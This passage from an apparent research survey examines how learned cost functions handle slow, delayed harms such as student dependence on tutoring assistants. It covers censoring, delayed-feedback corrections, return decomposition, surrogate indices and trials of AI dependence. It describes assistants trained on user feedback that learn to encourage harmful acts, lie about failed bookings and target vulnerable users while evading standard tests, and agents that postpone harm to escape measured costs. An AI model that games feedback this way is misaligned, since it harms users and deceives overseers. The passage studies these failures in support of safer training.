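Most of the improvement came from the sequence model, and the learned cost added 0.7 to 2.8 percentage points. A policy can also score well without being better for patients. Less ill patients generally need smaller doses and survive more often, so a policy that recommends small doses for everyone would tend to match the doses survivors received.

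The policy with the learned cost never recommended a vasopressor dose above 0.75 micrograms per kilogram per minute, a level associated with higher mortality. Physicians exceeded that level in 2.27% of steps and the standard algorithm in 7.44%. But the policy's highest dose was 0.11, while typical doses are between 0.1 and 0.2. It would probably undertreat many patients, although Fang and colleagues say it is not overly conservative, and it does give more than a policy with a hand-written cost, which gave almost none. It ranked best of the ten policies compared under one standard method of estimating a policy's value from old records, and worst under another.

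Fang and colleagues acknowledge that their experts may not have been optimal. Their study shows that a history-dependent cost can be learned from existing records, but we cannot tell from it whether that cost measures dangerous treatment or serious illness.

### What a latent state tracks

A model trained to predict a teacher's flags could confuse dependence with something else in the same way. In the 100 runs above, "dependence has reached 3" and "the assistant has solved more than nine exercises" both predict every flag correctly. A sequence model could learn either rule and score perfectly on similar runs. But an agent trained on the second rule could solve nine exercises in a row, well past the point of no return.

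Dependence may also correlate with using the assistant more, or later at night. Early and colleagues point out that a hidden state may be a feature of the evaluator's psychology, so the latent state could describe the judge instead of the student. If a teacher flags more students when tired, a model can improve its predictions by learning when the teacher is tired.

The record may leave out some of what matters. Two students with identical records can have different levels of dependence, for example because one practises with a friend and the other uses a second assistant. No summary of the record can then recover $x$ exactly, so the model has to track how likely each level is. If a student is equally likely to be at $x=0$ or $x=2$, the average is 1. Solving is safe at 0 and 1 but irreversible at 2, so a model that tracked only the average would wrongly treat solving as safe for this student.

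To find out what a latent state tracks, researchers would have to vary its possible causes separately. In the tutoring example, they could randomly assign students to different treatments and compare the changes in the latent state:

| Treatment | If it tracks dependence | If it tracks solved exercises | If it tracks time spent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two exercises solved in a row instead of apart | Higher peak | Same peak | Same peak |
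| Longer sessions, all coached | No rise | No rise | Rises faster |
| Extra coaching at $x=1$ or 2, in the same total time | Falls | No change | No change |

These treatments keep $x$ below 3 if the students start at 0, though with real students nobody would know the threshold in advance. The researchers would also need a measure of dependence that is left out of the training data, such as a test taken without the assistant. The latent state should predict this measure even among students with the same number of solved exercises and hours of use. It should also rise early enough to protect students. In the example, five sessions pass between the point of no return and the visible harm, so a latent state that rises just before the flag could predict flags well and still be too late.

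As with audits, researchers have to repeat the independent test after each change to the assistant, because training an agent on the learned cost changes the data. If the latent state partly tracks late-night use, for example, the agent can lower its cost by ending late sessions early while still solving every exercise. This would lower the estimated dependence without reducing the real dependence.

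## When the label arrives long after the action

A learner that can track a student's dependence still has to wait for somebody to label the harm. In the tutoring example, the decisive action is solving an exercise at $x=2$, which moves the student to $x=3$. The harm becomes visible five sessions later. With real students the wait could last months, during which the student seems fine in the records.

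The delay between an action and its label has three parts, and each causes a different problem:

- *The harm takes time to build.* From $x=3$ to $x=7$ the student can still work alone, so a test of that ability finds nothing wrong, however often the teacher repeats it. Meanwhile the assistant takes more actions, all of them closer to the label than the one that mattered.
- *Somebody has to notice the harm.* A student who crosses to $x=3$ in session 3 reaches $x=8$ in session 8. A teacher who reviews runs only after session 20 finds out 12 sessions later, and the assistant may treat many new students the same way in the meantime. More frequent tests shorten this part.
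- *Somebody has to report it.* A teacher may take weeks to enter a flag, and some harmed students never complain. The harm is known to someone, but the learner still counts the run as harmless.

The total delay is the sum of these parts. Suppose reports arrive after an exponentially distributed delay with a mean of 60 days, so that each day brings in the same fraction of the reports still outstanding. The middle column below shows how many reports have arrived by a given number of days after the harm. The last column counts days from the action instead, and assumes the harm also takes a random time to build, with the same distribution.

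| Days | Reports arrived, counting from the harm | Reports arrived, counting from the action |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 39% | 9% |
| 60 | 63% | 26% |
| 120 | 86% | 59% |
| 180 | 95% | 80% |

### Harm after the last label

Suppose the teacher checks the student after every session, but the run ends after session 20. If the student crosses to $x=3$ in session 15, the harm becomes visible in session 20, when the teacher can still flag it. If the student crosses in session 16 or later, the run ends before the harm becomes visible. This is *censoring*, the loss of a label because observation ended before it could arrive. A learner that treats "no flag" as "no harm" counts all of these censored runs as safe.

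An agent trained to avoid flags would exploit this the same way as the tutor hired for 20 sessions, by solving every exercise at the end. The best policy that never receives a flag solves 13 exercises and earns a total reward of 18.6, compared with 11 exercises and 18.2 for the best policy that never crosses to 3. Its flag rate is zero, although every student leaves with a dependence of 6 or 7. The agent can find this policy through ordinary training, without understanding flags, because exercises solved late in the run earn reward at no recorded cost.

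Censoring also distorts the learned cost. Suppose 30 students in the records cross to 3, 10 by session 15 and 20 later. Solving at $x=2$ then occurs 10 times in flagged runs and 20 times in accepted ones. RLSF compares these counts, so it would estimate a 67% chance that the step is safe and set its cost to zero.

A simple remedy is to leave out actions too recent to have produced a flag. If the learner uses only the first 15 sessions of each run, solving at $x=2$ occurs only in flagged runs and receives a cost. The designer then has to apply that cost in the last five sessions too. A cost function that could depend on the session number would have no data for those sessions and might assign them no cost. The remedy is exact in this example because the delay is always five sessions. When delays vary, any cut-off either keeps some actions whose flags have not yet arrived or discards useful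 data.

### Correcting for reports still on the way

Suppose an assistant harms 100 of 1,000 students on the same day. After 30 days, 39 reports have arrived, so the harm rate appears to be 3.9% instead of 10%. The correction is to divide by the share of reports that should have arrived by then. If $\eta$ is the true probability of harm and $F(w)$ is the share of reports that arrive within a waiting time $w$,

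$$P(\text{report within } w)=\eta\,F(w),\qquad F(w)=1-e^{-w/\mu}$$

for exponential delays with mean $\mu$. Here $F(30)=0.39$, and 3.9% divided by 0.39 gives 10%.

In practice each person has a different waiting time. The best-known solution comes from online advertising, where a user may click on an advertisement today and buy the product weeks later. Advertisers call the purchase a conversion. Chapelle (2014), in *Modeling Delayed Feedback in Display Advertising*, trains two models together, one for whether a conversion will ever happen and one for how long it takes. Applied to harm, the two kinds of record have these probabilities:

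$$\text{report after a delay } d:\;\; \eta\,\tfrac{1}{\mu}e^{-d/\mu},\qquad
\text{no report after waiting } w:\;\; 1-\eta+\eta\,e^{-w/\mu}.$$

The second expression covers both the case where no harm occurred, which has probability $1-\eta$, and the case where harm occurred but the report has not yet arrived. Both $\eta$ and $\mu$ can depend on what the record contains about the case, and training adjusts them to make the observed reports and silences as probable as possible.

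The model therefore treats the lack of a report as evidence of no harm, and this evidence gets stronger with time. In the example, 61 of the 961 students without a report after 30 days have been harmed, or 6.3%. After 180 days without a report, the chance that a student has been harmed is about 0.6%, and the learner can safely treat the case as harmless.

Later methods relax some of the assumptions or make training easier. Yoshikawa and Imai (2018), in *A Nonparametric Delayed Feedback Model for Conversion Rate Prediction*, point out that real delays are often periodic rather than exponential. They build the delay distribution from many small bumps placed along the time axis, with the height of each bump depending on the user and the advertisement. Reports from schools would probably be periodic too, clustering around exams and the end of term.

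*Follow the Prophet* (2021) describes a method for models that update continuously. Each new case immediately enters the training data as a negative, and if a conversion arrives later, the system adds a second copy as a positive. With 1,000 students and 100 harms, the data eventually contain 1,000 negatives and 100 positives, so a classifier would predict a harm rate of $100/1{,}100$, or 9.1%. Dividing this prediction $b$ by $1-b$ recovers the true 10%. Until the late reports arrive, though, recent behaviour still looks too safe.

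*TWICE* (Li, Sha and colleagues, 2026) trains the conversion model on recent clicks, each checked once after a short wait, and uses late conversions only to train the delay model. It also corrects a bias in the late arrivals. If the number of users has just doubled, most of today's conversions come from recent clicks, which makes delays look shorter than they are. In a live test on the advertising system of the video company Kwai, the method increased conversions by 2.1% and revenue by 1.9%.

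An advertising system handles billions of requests a day and records purchases automatically. Harm reports are much rarer, and some never arrive. If only half of the harmed students ever report the harm, these corrections converge on half the true harm rate, however long the learner waits.

### When the delay is unknown or the agent can change it

All of these corrections need a good estimate of the delay, and early reports contain little information about it. Compare two possible explanations for the 39 reports among 1,000 students:

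| Explanation | Students harmed | Mean delay | Reports, days 1–15 | Reports, days 16–30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Less harm, faster reports | 100 | 60 days | 22 | 17 |
| More harm, slower reports | 200 | 137 days | 21 | 19 |

The expected counts differ by one or two reports, far less than chance variation, so nobody could tell from a month of data that the second assistant harms twice as many students. Li and colleagues note the same ambiguity in advertising, where short-term data cannot distinguish few eventual conversions from slow ones. *Quantifying Spatial Under-reporting Disparities in Resident Crowdsourcing* (2022) makes a similar point about public reporting, where how often incidents happen is difficult to separate from how quickly people report them.

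The reports that have already arrived are a biased sample for estimating the delay, because the slow ones are missing. The 2024 guide *Best practices for estimating and reporting epidemiological delay distributions of infectious diseases* warns that ignoring this bias leads to underestimates of the mean delay. In the example, the reports that arrive within 30 days have an average delay of only 14 days. A designer who took 14 days as the true mean would conclude that 89% of reports had arrived and estimate 44 harmed students instead of 100.

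Shikuri and Fujisawa (2025), in *Learning Survival Models with Right-Censored Reporting Delays*, model the time until the harm and the time until its report as separate random delays. When a report arrives, it also reveals when the harm happened. The probability of hearing nothing by time $y$ is then

$$P(\text{no report by } y)=S_1(y)+\int_0^y f_1(t)\,S_2(y-t)\,dt ,$$

where $S_1(y)$ is the probability that the harm has not happened by $y$, $f_1(t)$ is the probability density of harm at time $t$, and $S_2(y-t)$ is the probability that a report takes longer than the time left. They prove that their estimates approach the true values as data accumulate, but a short observation period can break the necessary conditions. For example, no data from the first 30 days can determine a separate harm rate for the second month. Their remedy is to learn part of the model from a related group with complete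 follow-up and estimate the rest from the new group. A designer could learn reporting delays from last year's students, provided that this year's students report in the same way.

That condition is likely to fail when the agent's behaviour affects the delay. Suppose a gentler tutoring style makes students dependent more slowly, so the mean delay is 120 days instead of 60. After 30 days, only 22% of the harm reports for the gentler style have arrived, compared with 39% for the old style. If the gentler style harms 17% of students and the old one harms 10%, the early report rates are 3.8% for the gentler style and 3.9% for the old one. A correction that assumes a 60-day mean delay for both styles divides both rates by the same number, so the more harmful style appears slightly safer.

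An optimiser that compares styles this way can lower its measured cost by preventing harm or by postponing it, and postponing may be easier. A designer could estimate a separate delay for each style, but would need to follow some students on each one long enough to see the reports that arrive late.

### How a late cost reaches an early action

Suppose the flag arrives and the learner assigns the whole cost to the moment the harm becomes visible. An agent can still learn to coach at $x=2$, because it chooses actions by their expected future cost.

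The discount factor reduces the weight of later costs. With $\gamma=0.9$, a cost of 1 that comes five sessions later counts as 0.59, which still matters. With $\gamma=0.99$, a cost of 1 that comes 500 steps later counts as only $0.99^{500}=0.0066$. Suppose the designer sets a budget of 0.01, meaning that the assistant may harm at most one student in 100. With this discount, the assistant could harm every student and stay within the budget, as long as each harm came 500 steps after the start.

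Choosing $\gamma$ to suit the delay is better than multiplying the cost by 150, which would restore the late harm to its proper size but make an immediate harm count 150 times too much. With $\gamma=0.999$, 61% of the cost remains after 500 steps. The designer can also use longer steps. If 500 messages make up 25 sessions and each session counts as one step, $\gamma=0.99$ leaves 78%.

A discount close to 1 makes learning harder, though. The estimate for an early action then depends on what happens over hundreds of later steps, and most of the variation in those steps has nothing to do with the action. Many algorithms also update each state's estimate from the next state's, so information about a late cost moves back only one step per update. Both problems would be smaller if the cost came sooner after the action that caused it.

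### Moving the cost back to its cause

*Return decomposition* divides a total that arrives at the end of an episode among the earlier steps. *RUDDER* (2018) trains a recurrent network to predict the final total from the episode so far, then assigns each step the change it makes to the prediction.

The tutoring example shows how this works. Suppose the records come from a tutor who solves 30% of exercises at random, and that the network predicts the chance of a flag perfectly. In one run, the tutor happens to solve the first three exercises:

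| Session | Predicted chance of a flag afterwards | Cost assigned to the session |
|---|---|---|
| Before the first | 0.27 | – |
| 1: solve at $x=0$ | 0.31 | 0.04 |
| 2: solve at $x=1$ | 0.49 | 0.18 |
| 3: solve at $x=2$ | 1.00 | 0.51 |
| Each later session | 1.00 | 0 |

The decisive act receives the largest share of the cost, and the sessions between the point of no return and the flag receive none. If the tutor had coached in session 3, the prediction would have fallen to 0.28, so coaching would have received a cost of about −0.2. Negative costs give an agent an incentive to help students recover, which a method that allows only positive costs would not.

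On tasks with delayed rewards, *RUDDER* learned faster than reward shaping and standard methods such as Q(λ) and SARSA(λ), by margins far too large to be due to chance. Gelo and colleagues apply the same general idea to costs by spreading a monitor's stop signal over the steps before it.

Other methods fit the shares directly. *Episodic Return Decomposition by Difference of Implicitly Assigned Sub-Trajectory Reward* (2023) describes several. The simplest gives every step an equal share of the total. Another trains a network to score each step so that the scores add up to the total, but this requires processing the entire episode for every update. *Randomised return decomposition* uses a random sample of steps instead. In an episode of 20 sessions, it might score five, multiply the sum of their scores by four and compare the result with the total. Larger samples make this estimate more accurate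 but take more computation.

The 2023 paper's own method learns to score parts of an episode so that, when the episode is cut in two, the scores of the two parts add up to the total. It then calculates each step's share from the difference between the scores of a part with and without that step.

TraCeS also reads an episode in order, but it estimates whether a violation has already happened, whereas *RUDDER* forecasts the final result. In Low and colleagues' simulated tasks, the learned costs typically peaked near the moment when the true total cost crossed its limit. Every unsafe step in those tasks added to the true cost immediately, so the cause and the violation were close together. The result therefore does not show that TraCeS could find a cause many sessions earlier. TraCeS also did noticeably worse on some tasks when it had only one label at the end of each episode.

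None of these methods can redistribute a cost that never arrived. If the student crosses to $x=3$ in session 16, no flag can arrive by session 20, so even with a perfect predictor the decisive act receives a cost of zero. The predictions also depend on which tutor produced the records. If that tutor had solved half of all exercises, the predicted chance of a flag would be 74% before the first session, and the decisive act would receive only 0.14. A designer who reads these shares as amounts of blame would therefore assign the same act different blame depending on the tutor.

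### Early signs of late outcomes

Instead of waiting for the final outcome, a designer can measure something earlier that predicts it. The *surrogate index* of Susan Athey and colleagues combines several early measurements into one prediction. It first uses historical records to learn how the early measurements relate to the late outcome. It then applies this relationship to a new experiment in which only the early measurements are available. *The Proximal Surrogate Index* (2026) lists its three assumptions:

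1. People in the new experiment receive one treatment or the other for reasons unrelated to their outcomes, as in a randomised trial.
2. Once we know the early measurements and a person's background, the treatment tells us nothing more about the late outcome. This is the *surrogacy* assumption.
3. The relationship between early measurements and the late outcome is the same in the historical records and in the experiment.

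Surrogacy is the hardest condition to satisfy for a tutoring assistant. Suppose students take an unaided test after five sessions, and past records show that 5% of those who passed and 40% of those who failed became dependent within a year. Under the current assistant 80% pass, so 12% should become dependent. Under a new version 90% pass, which predicts 8.5%. But if the new version raises scores by drilling students for the test, 15% of those who pass might become dependent. The true figure would then be 17.5%, and choosing by the index would have selected the worse assistant. Training an agent to maximise the index would push it towards such shortcuts.

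Historical records can also mislead when a third factor affects both measurements. A motivated student may do well on the early test and stay independent later, even if the test score has no effect. *Nonparametric Jackknife Instrumental Variable Estimation and Confounding Robust Surrogate Indices* (2024) explains that this leads researchers to overestimate the long-term effect. In the worst case, a change improves the early measurement but harms the late outcome, which statisticians call the *surrogate paradox*.

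The best evidence on how often short-term and long-term effects differ comes from online platforms. *Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026) reports the conclusions of a workshop with 26 experts from 15 platforms and four universities. Most participants thought that the two kinds of effect usually point in the same direction. In 200 experiments at Netflix, decisions based on two weeks of data matched those based on two months of data 95% of the time.

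*Targeting for Long-Term Outcomes* (2020) compared a surrogate index with actual revenue over 18 months. From the second month on, the estimated effects were indistinguishable from the true ones. However, a policy that directly maximised revenue over the first one to six months did not detectably improve on the existing policy. A model that relates early measurements to the late outcome can be much more useful than the early measurements alone.

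The exceptions are the cases most like slow relational harm. Sigerson and colleagues describe an experiment in which Facebook removed some of its quality filters for a random group of users, mainly those against clickbait and pages full of advertisements. After one month, these users were seeing about 0.4% more posts. After two years, they were less active than other users. When Microsoft deliberately made Bing's search results worse, people at first put more effort into their searches but "gradually lost confidence" and came back less often. In both cases, activity rose or held up at first while something like trust was declining.

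Dependence could be even harder to detect with these measurements. Platforms mostly measure whether people come back, and a dependent student comes back more, so a surrogate that perfectly predicted long-term use would count the harm as a success. *Evaluating the Surrogate Index as a Decision-Making Tool* (2023), which examined the Netflix experiments, argues that the benefit of running more and faster tests outweighs the reliability lost by not waiting. That is reasonable when the company can reverse a bad decision, but a student may already be too dependent to recover by the time the company changes the assistant back.

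Some learners use partial outcomes as they arrive. *Impatient Bandits* (2023) studies a *bandit*, a learner that repeatedly chooses among several options and learns from the results. Here the options are recommendations, and the outcome is how active a user remains over many days. The learner updates its estimate of the final outcome after each day. The paper compares this method with waiting for the full outcome and with using only the second day of activity. Waiting performed poorly in every experiment because the learner had to choose without information until the first outcomes were complete, which would mean 60 days of daily choices for a 60-day outcome. A later paper with the same main title, *Impatient Bandits* (2025), compares the method with an otherwise identical learner that ignores partial results.

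Partial outcomes help only if they reveal the harm as it builds. In the tutoring example, a yes-or-no test of whether the student can work alone has the same result at every level of dependence from 0 to 7. A test that measured the level itself would show it rising from session to session, and the assistant could detect the problem while the student was still at level 2.

### Judging advice after simulating its consequences

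A designer can also simulate the late outcome and show it to the person who gives the label. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) developed this method in *RLHS* for language models that give advice. They point out that a person who rates advice immediately has to predict how it will turn out, and the advice itself can influence the prediction. If a shopping assistant falsely says that a television has the right resolution, the customer may give it a high rating before discovering the error. Training on these ratings then rewards the assistant for raising expectations.

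Reinforcement Learning from Hindsight Simulation (RLHS) delays the rating until the evaluator has seen a simulated result. After the user receives the advice and decides what to do, a second model simulates what happens, such as whether the product meets the user's needs. The simulation doesn't use the assistant's claims, so false claims cannot improve the simulated result.

For training, the researchers collected 10,000 comparisons for each type of advice, with a large language model serving as both the user and the simulator. They then tested a shopping assistant with 200 human participants across ten scenarios. The *true utility* in the table is −1 for a purchase that fails the user's requirement, 0 for no purchase, and up to 1 for a suitable purchase at the lowest available price. Ratings run from 1 to 5.

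| Measure | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained on hindsight ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Rating before the outcome | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after the outcome | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Share who regretted their decision | 64% | 23% |

Participants rated the two assistants almost equally until they learned the outcome, so immediate ratings alone would not have shown that one assistant was leaving its users worse off than if they had bought nothing.

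This is strong evidence for judging an action after its outcome, but the outcome in these tests was easy to simulate. A table of product features determined whether a purchase met the requirement. To simulate a student's dependence after a year, the designer would already need to know how dependence develops, which is what they were trying to learn. If the simulator assumed that students always recover, the evaluator would see a student who had recovered, and the assistant would learn that solving every exercise is fine. Liang and colleagues acknowledge that complex processes with many stages will need simulations that adapt to the situation.

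### What delay costs a learner in theory

Theorists measure the effect of delay using *regret*, which is how much less total reward a learner gets while learning than the best policy would have gotten. In the following results, $K$ is the number of episodes, $H$ the number of steps in each, $S$ the number of states and $A$ the number of actions.

Howson, Pike-Burke and Filippi (2021), in *Optimism and Delays in Episodic Reinforcement Learning*, study a fixed environment in which the results of each episode arrive after a random delay $\tau$. For a large class of algorithms, and leaving out smaller terms, they prove that

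$$\text{regret}\;\lesssim\; B\,H\sqrt{SAK}\;+\;B'\,HSA\;\mathbb{E}[\tau],$$

where $B$ and $B'$ depend on the algorithm and the size of the problem. The first term is the usual cost of learning. The second is the extra cost of delay, which depends on the average delay but doesn't grow with the number of episodes. Over a long enough period, the loss per episode therefore shrinks towards zero, as it would without delay. An older approach runs a separate copy of the algorithm for each outstanding result, which multiplies the regret by the longest possible delay.

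The delay in these formulas is measured in episodes, not days. If an assistant starts working with 100 new students a day and reports take 60 days on average, about 6,000 episodes are awaiting results at any time. If the current policy harms 5% of students, about 300 of those 6,000 will be harmed, and the learner hasn't yet received the reports. In the theory, this is a one-time loss from learning, but those students would still be harmed.

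Delay costs more when the environment keeps changing. Lancewicki, Rosenberg and Mansour (2020), in *Learning Adversarial Markov Decision Processes with Delayed Feedback*, gave the first results for costs that can change arbitrarily from one episode to the next. When the learner eventually sees the whole cost function of each episode, the regret grows with $\sqrt{K+D}$, where $D$ is the sum of all the delays. Kulkarni, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Introducing Feedback Delays to Non-Delayed Adversarial MDPs*, consider the harder case in which the learner sees only the costs of the steps it took. Leaving out logarithmic factors and terms that don't grow with $K$ or $D$, the best known bounds are now

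$$H\sqrt{SAK}+H\sqrt{D}\;\;\lesssim\;\;\text{regret}\;\;\lesssim\;\; H^{5/2}\sqrt{SAK}+H^3\sqrt{D}.$$

The left side is a limit that no algorithm can beat in every case, and the right side is what the paper's algorithm achieves. The two sides match except in their dependence on $H$. If every result takes $d$ episodes to arrive, then $D=Kd$, and the delay term per episode is proportional to $\sqrt{d/K}$, which is small only when $K$ is much larger than $d$. With $d=6{,}000$, this factor is still 0.1 after 600,000 episodes, and it is then multiplied by powers of $H$.

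These guarantees don't cover many of the difficulties of slow harm. They assume that all feedback eventually arrives and gives a cost for each step, instead of one flag for the whole episode. Howson and colleagues also assume that delays are independent and have the same distribution throughout, so the policy cannot affect them. Each episode starts afresh, whereas a student who became dependent last term begins the next term dependent.

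### Old labels for a new policy

By the time a label arrives, the assistant has usually changed. A report in June may concern a conversation in January with a version that no longer exists. If the new version still chooses among the same actions, the learner can reweight the old records by multiplying each run's weight by the ratio of the new policy's probability of taking the recorded actions to the old policy's. This needs no model of the students, because the ratio involves only the assistant's choices.

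The correction works well only while the policies stay close. Suppose the old policy solved each exercise with probability 0.5, regardless of the student, and we have 1,000 runs of 20 sessions:

| New probability of solving | Equivalent number of runs from the new policy |
|---|---|
| 0.45 | 820 |
| 0.30 | 51 |

In the second row, a few old runs resemble the new policy and receive most of the weight. If each run had 100 sessions, the 1,000 old runs would be worth less than one run from the new policy. If the new policy takes an action that the old one never took, no weighting can show whether that action is harmful.

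Kulkarni and colleagues use a related correction, rejection sampling, which randomly keeps or discards whole runs according to the same kind of ratio. They apply it in reverse, so that runs from later policies can help evaluate an earlier one. Their algorithm limits how much the policy changes in each episode, which keeps the ratios manageable during the delay. A developer could do the same by updating an assistant slowly, but would then also be slow to fix a known harm.

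The students may change too. Suppose 20% of January's students were vulnerable, with a harm rate of 30%, and the rest had a rate of 5%, for an average of 10%. If half of June's students are vulnerable, reweighting the two groups gives an estimate of 17.5%. This is correct as long as the record shows who is vulnerable and the rate within each group stays the same. The rates could change if, for example, all students have started using a second assistant that makes them dependent sooner.

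The delay can also change. Suppose a new reporting button halves the average delay from 60 days to 30. After 30 days, 63 of 100 harms have led to a report instead of 39. A correction based on the old delay would estimate 161 harms, although the number of harmed students hasn't changed. Li and colleagues assume a stable delay within each group of similar cases, and this change would violate that assumption until the model had learned the new pattern.

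A developer can avoid these problems by keeping a random group of users on one version of the assistant until the late outcomes arrive. Sigerson and colleagues conclude that nothing replaces a well-run long-term experiment, but they also list treatments that change over time as an open problem. If the assistant changes every month, a year-long experiment measures the effect of a version that everyone else stopped using 11 months before the experiment ended. If that version is harmful, the students in the experiment will have used it for the whole year.

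## Can these methods learn slow harms in relationships with people?

A year-long experiment helps only if somebody has decided what to measure at the end. This was easy in the tutoring example, because dependence was a whole number and the teacher tested a single skill. Dependence on a real AI system has no natural unit. Researchers have tried to measure it with questionnaires, choices that take some effort, and signs in the conversations.

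### What could serve as a label

*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes a trial by the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI in which 981 adults talked to ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. The researchers randomly assigned each person to text, a neutral voice or an expressive voice, and to personal, non-personal or open-ended topics. A questionnaire scored emotional dependence from 1 to 5, based on distress at separation and a feeling of needing the chatbot. People who spent more time with the chatbot each day were lonelier and more dependent at the end of the month, and saw less of other people. These associations were small, and average dependence after the first week was only 1.45. People assigned personal topics were slightly lonelier but less dependent than those assigned open-ended ones, so a cost function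 that penalised personal talk could reduce loneliness but increase dependence.

*Stumbling Into AI Emotional Dependence* (2026) uses another question from the same trial, about whether participants would rather discuss personal issues with a human or an AI. It argues that routine use shifts people towards preferring the AI. But every participant used a chatbot, so the trial cannot separate the effect of chatbot use from the effects of anything else that changed during the month.

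A larger study, *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025), adjusted a language model's internal activity to produce five versions, from cold and formal to openly seeking a relationship. In the main trial, 2,028 British adults talked to one version for 5 to 10 minutes every weekday for four weeks. Compared with the colder versions, the relationship-seeking ones raised sadness at parting by 6 points on a 100-point scale and the wish for future AI companionship by almost as much. People also found them more engaging, but the gap shrank from 11 points in the first session to 4 in the twentieth.

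Kirk and colleagues treat this combination, wanting something more while liking it less, as an early sign of dependency. About 23% of participants showed it, and the relationship-seeking versions produced roughly one extra case for every 23 people. As a behavioural measure of attachment, the researchers let participants spend extra time saying goodbye to the AI, and 44% did. Yet the relationship-seeking versions had no detectable effect on emotional or social health. The trial is good evidence that an AI's behaviour can increase attachment, but at four weeks it was too short to show whether the attachment does damage.

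Loss of independent judgement can show up much sooner. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reports three experiments with 2,405 people in the United States. In one, 800 participants discussed a real conflict from their own lives with an AI that either endorsed or questioned what they had done. After eight exchanges, those the AI had endorsed rated themselves about 25% more in the right and were 10% less willing to repair the relationship. They also trusted the AI more and were 13% more inclined to return to it. Participants reported these intentions right after a single conversation, and the study didn't follow their relationships afterwards.

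Other researchers look for harm in ordinary transcripts. Sharma and colleagues used a language model to rate each conversation with Claude separately. They found that 0.048% of conversations showed signs that a user had adopted a distorted belief, and 0.018% showed signs that a user had acted against their own values. They consider these figures lower bounds, because people seldom return to a chat to report regret. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates that 0.03% of messages and 0.15% of users in a given week show possible signs of heightened emotional attachment. With 800 million weekly users, 0.15% would be 1.2 million people.

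In the donated companion chats that Nguyen and colleagues studied, only 9.8% of users' messages contained any of 14 behaviours associated with overreliance. Freely available language models could detect 12 of the 14 satisfactorily. No single behaviour reliably indicated harm. Harm depended more on how several behaviours combined and recurred.

*Living with AI Companions* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) has the longest follow-up. It surveyed 1,182 Character.AI users and reached 439 of them (37%) again after an average of 12 months. People who stayed heavily engaged reported lower well-being and less time with others in person.

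| Source | What the label records | What it applies to | When it is available |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nguyen and colleagues | Signs of overreliance | A message | As soon as someone reads it |
| Sharma and colleagues | Potential for harm, and signs of it | A conversation | After the conversation |
| Cheng and colleagues | Willingness to repair a conflict | A person, after one conversation | Immediately |
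| OpenAI | Possible heightened attachment | A message, or a user in one week | Within a week |
| Kirk and colleagues | Sadness at parting | A person | Every week for four weeks |
| Fang and colleagues | Dependence and loneliness | A person | After four weeks |
| Zhang and colleagues | Well-being | A person | After about 12 months |

The quick labels mostly record warning signs, while the labels closest to lasting damage come late and apply to a whole person. The MIT trial produced more than 300,000 messages but only 981 final dependence scores, about one per 300 messages. The two four-week trials still come closest to usable training data because they include both the conversations and later measurements of the same people. A learner could use them to learn which early signs predict the later scores.

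### Training on immediate approval

AI companies already have plenty of thumbs-up and thumbs-down labels from users. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) studied what a model learns from this kind of feedback. Language models simulated the users and rated an assistant's replies about personal problems, bookings, risky decisions and politics. The researchers trained the assistant on the ratings, collected new conversations and repeated the cycle.

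Within a few rounds, the assistant began to encourage users who wanted to take drugs or become violent, and to claim that failed bookings had succeeded. In the conversations about personal problems, the researchers then made only 2% of the users respond well to harmful encouragement. The assistant learned to recognise these users from their background descriptions and behaved properly with everyone else. Standard tests for flattery and toxic language didn't distinguish this assistant from the original.

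A learned cost with an average budget could miss the same pattern. Low and colleagues usually require 90% of episodes to be acceptable, and a system that harmed all of the vulnerable 2% would easily meet that target. It could also meet their stricter budget, which allows about one clearly harmful episode in 44, because 2% is one in 50. Protecting a small group requires a separate budget for that group, and therefore a way to identify its members.

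Williams and colleagues tried two remedies. Adding standard safety examples had little effect on the harmful encouragement, even when they made up three quarters of the training data. Using a second model to remove harmful conversations from the data worked better in some settings. But in the booking task, the assistant stopped lying about failed bookings and instead talked users out of their trips, which the second model was less likely to catch. An agent trained against a learned cost has the same incentive to shift towards harms the cost misses.

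These results come from small models and invented users, in conversations where only one or two exchanges counted for training. The researchers also tried up to ten exchanges, but training became unstable and harm did not increase much further. Later evidence from a real training system is milder. Sharma and colleagues tested a model that Anthropic had trained to score replies for helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness. They used it to choose the best of up to 32 replies to prompts designed to invite disempowering answers. Choosing replies this way did not much change the share of disempowering answers.

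Approval is more misleading about some harms than others. In the same study, conversations in which users seemed to have acted against their values received fewer thumbs-up than average, often because the users had already expressed regret. Conversations in which users had apparently adopted a false belief received more than average. Approval can therefore help identify harms that people notice, but many slow harms go unnoticed for a long time. Kirk and colleagues add that ratings from a first meeting overstate how engaging people will find a relationship-seeking AI later.

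### Cost models that judge one reply at a time

Safe RLHF, the training method with separate models for helpfulness and harm, is the closest thing to a learned cost in language model training. As *Provably Convergent Primal-Dual DPO for Constrained LLM Alignment* (2025) explains, its cost model learns from pairs of replies to the same message. A judge picks the more harmful one. If $m$ is the message and $y_1$ and $y_2$ are the replies, the model assumes that

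$$P(y_1\text{ judged more harmful}\mid m)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(c(m,y_1)-c(m,y_2))}} .$$

Two replies with equal costs are equally likely to be picked. If one reply's cost is higher by 1, it is picked 73% of the time. Training adjusts $c$ to fit the judges' choices.

Now suppose a student asks for help with an exercise, and the judge compares a full solution with a set of hints. Neither reply looks harmful, so their costs are about equal. If the judge sees only the present request, the costs stay about equal however dependent the student has become. Adding the earlier conversation to $m$ would help only if the judge could tell from it that this student was close to the point of no return.

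*Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* describes three newer methods. One replaces the average limit with a high-confidence guarantee, another constrains the whole distribution of costs, and the third simplifies the training. In all three, the judge still evaluates a single reply, and the cost applies to that reply.

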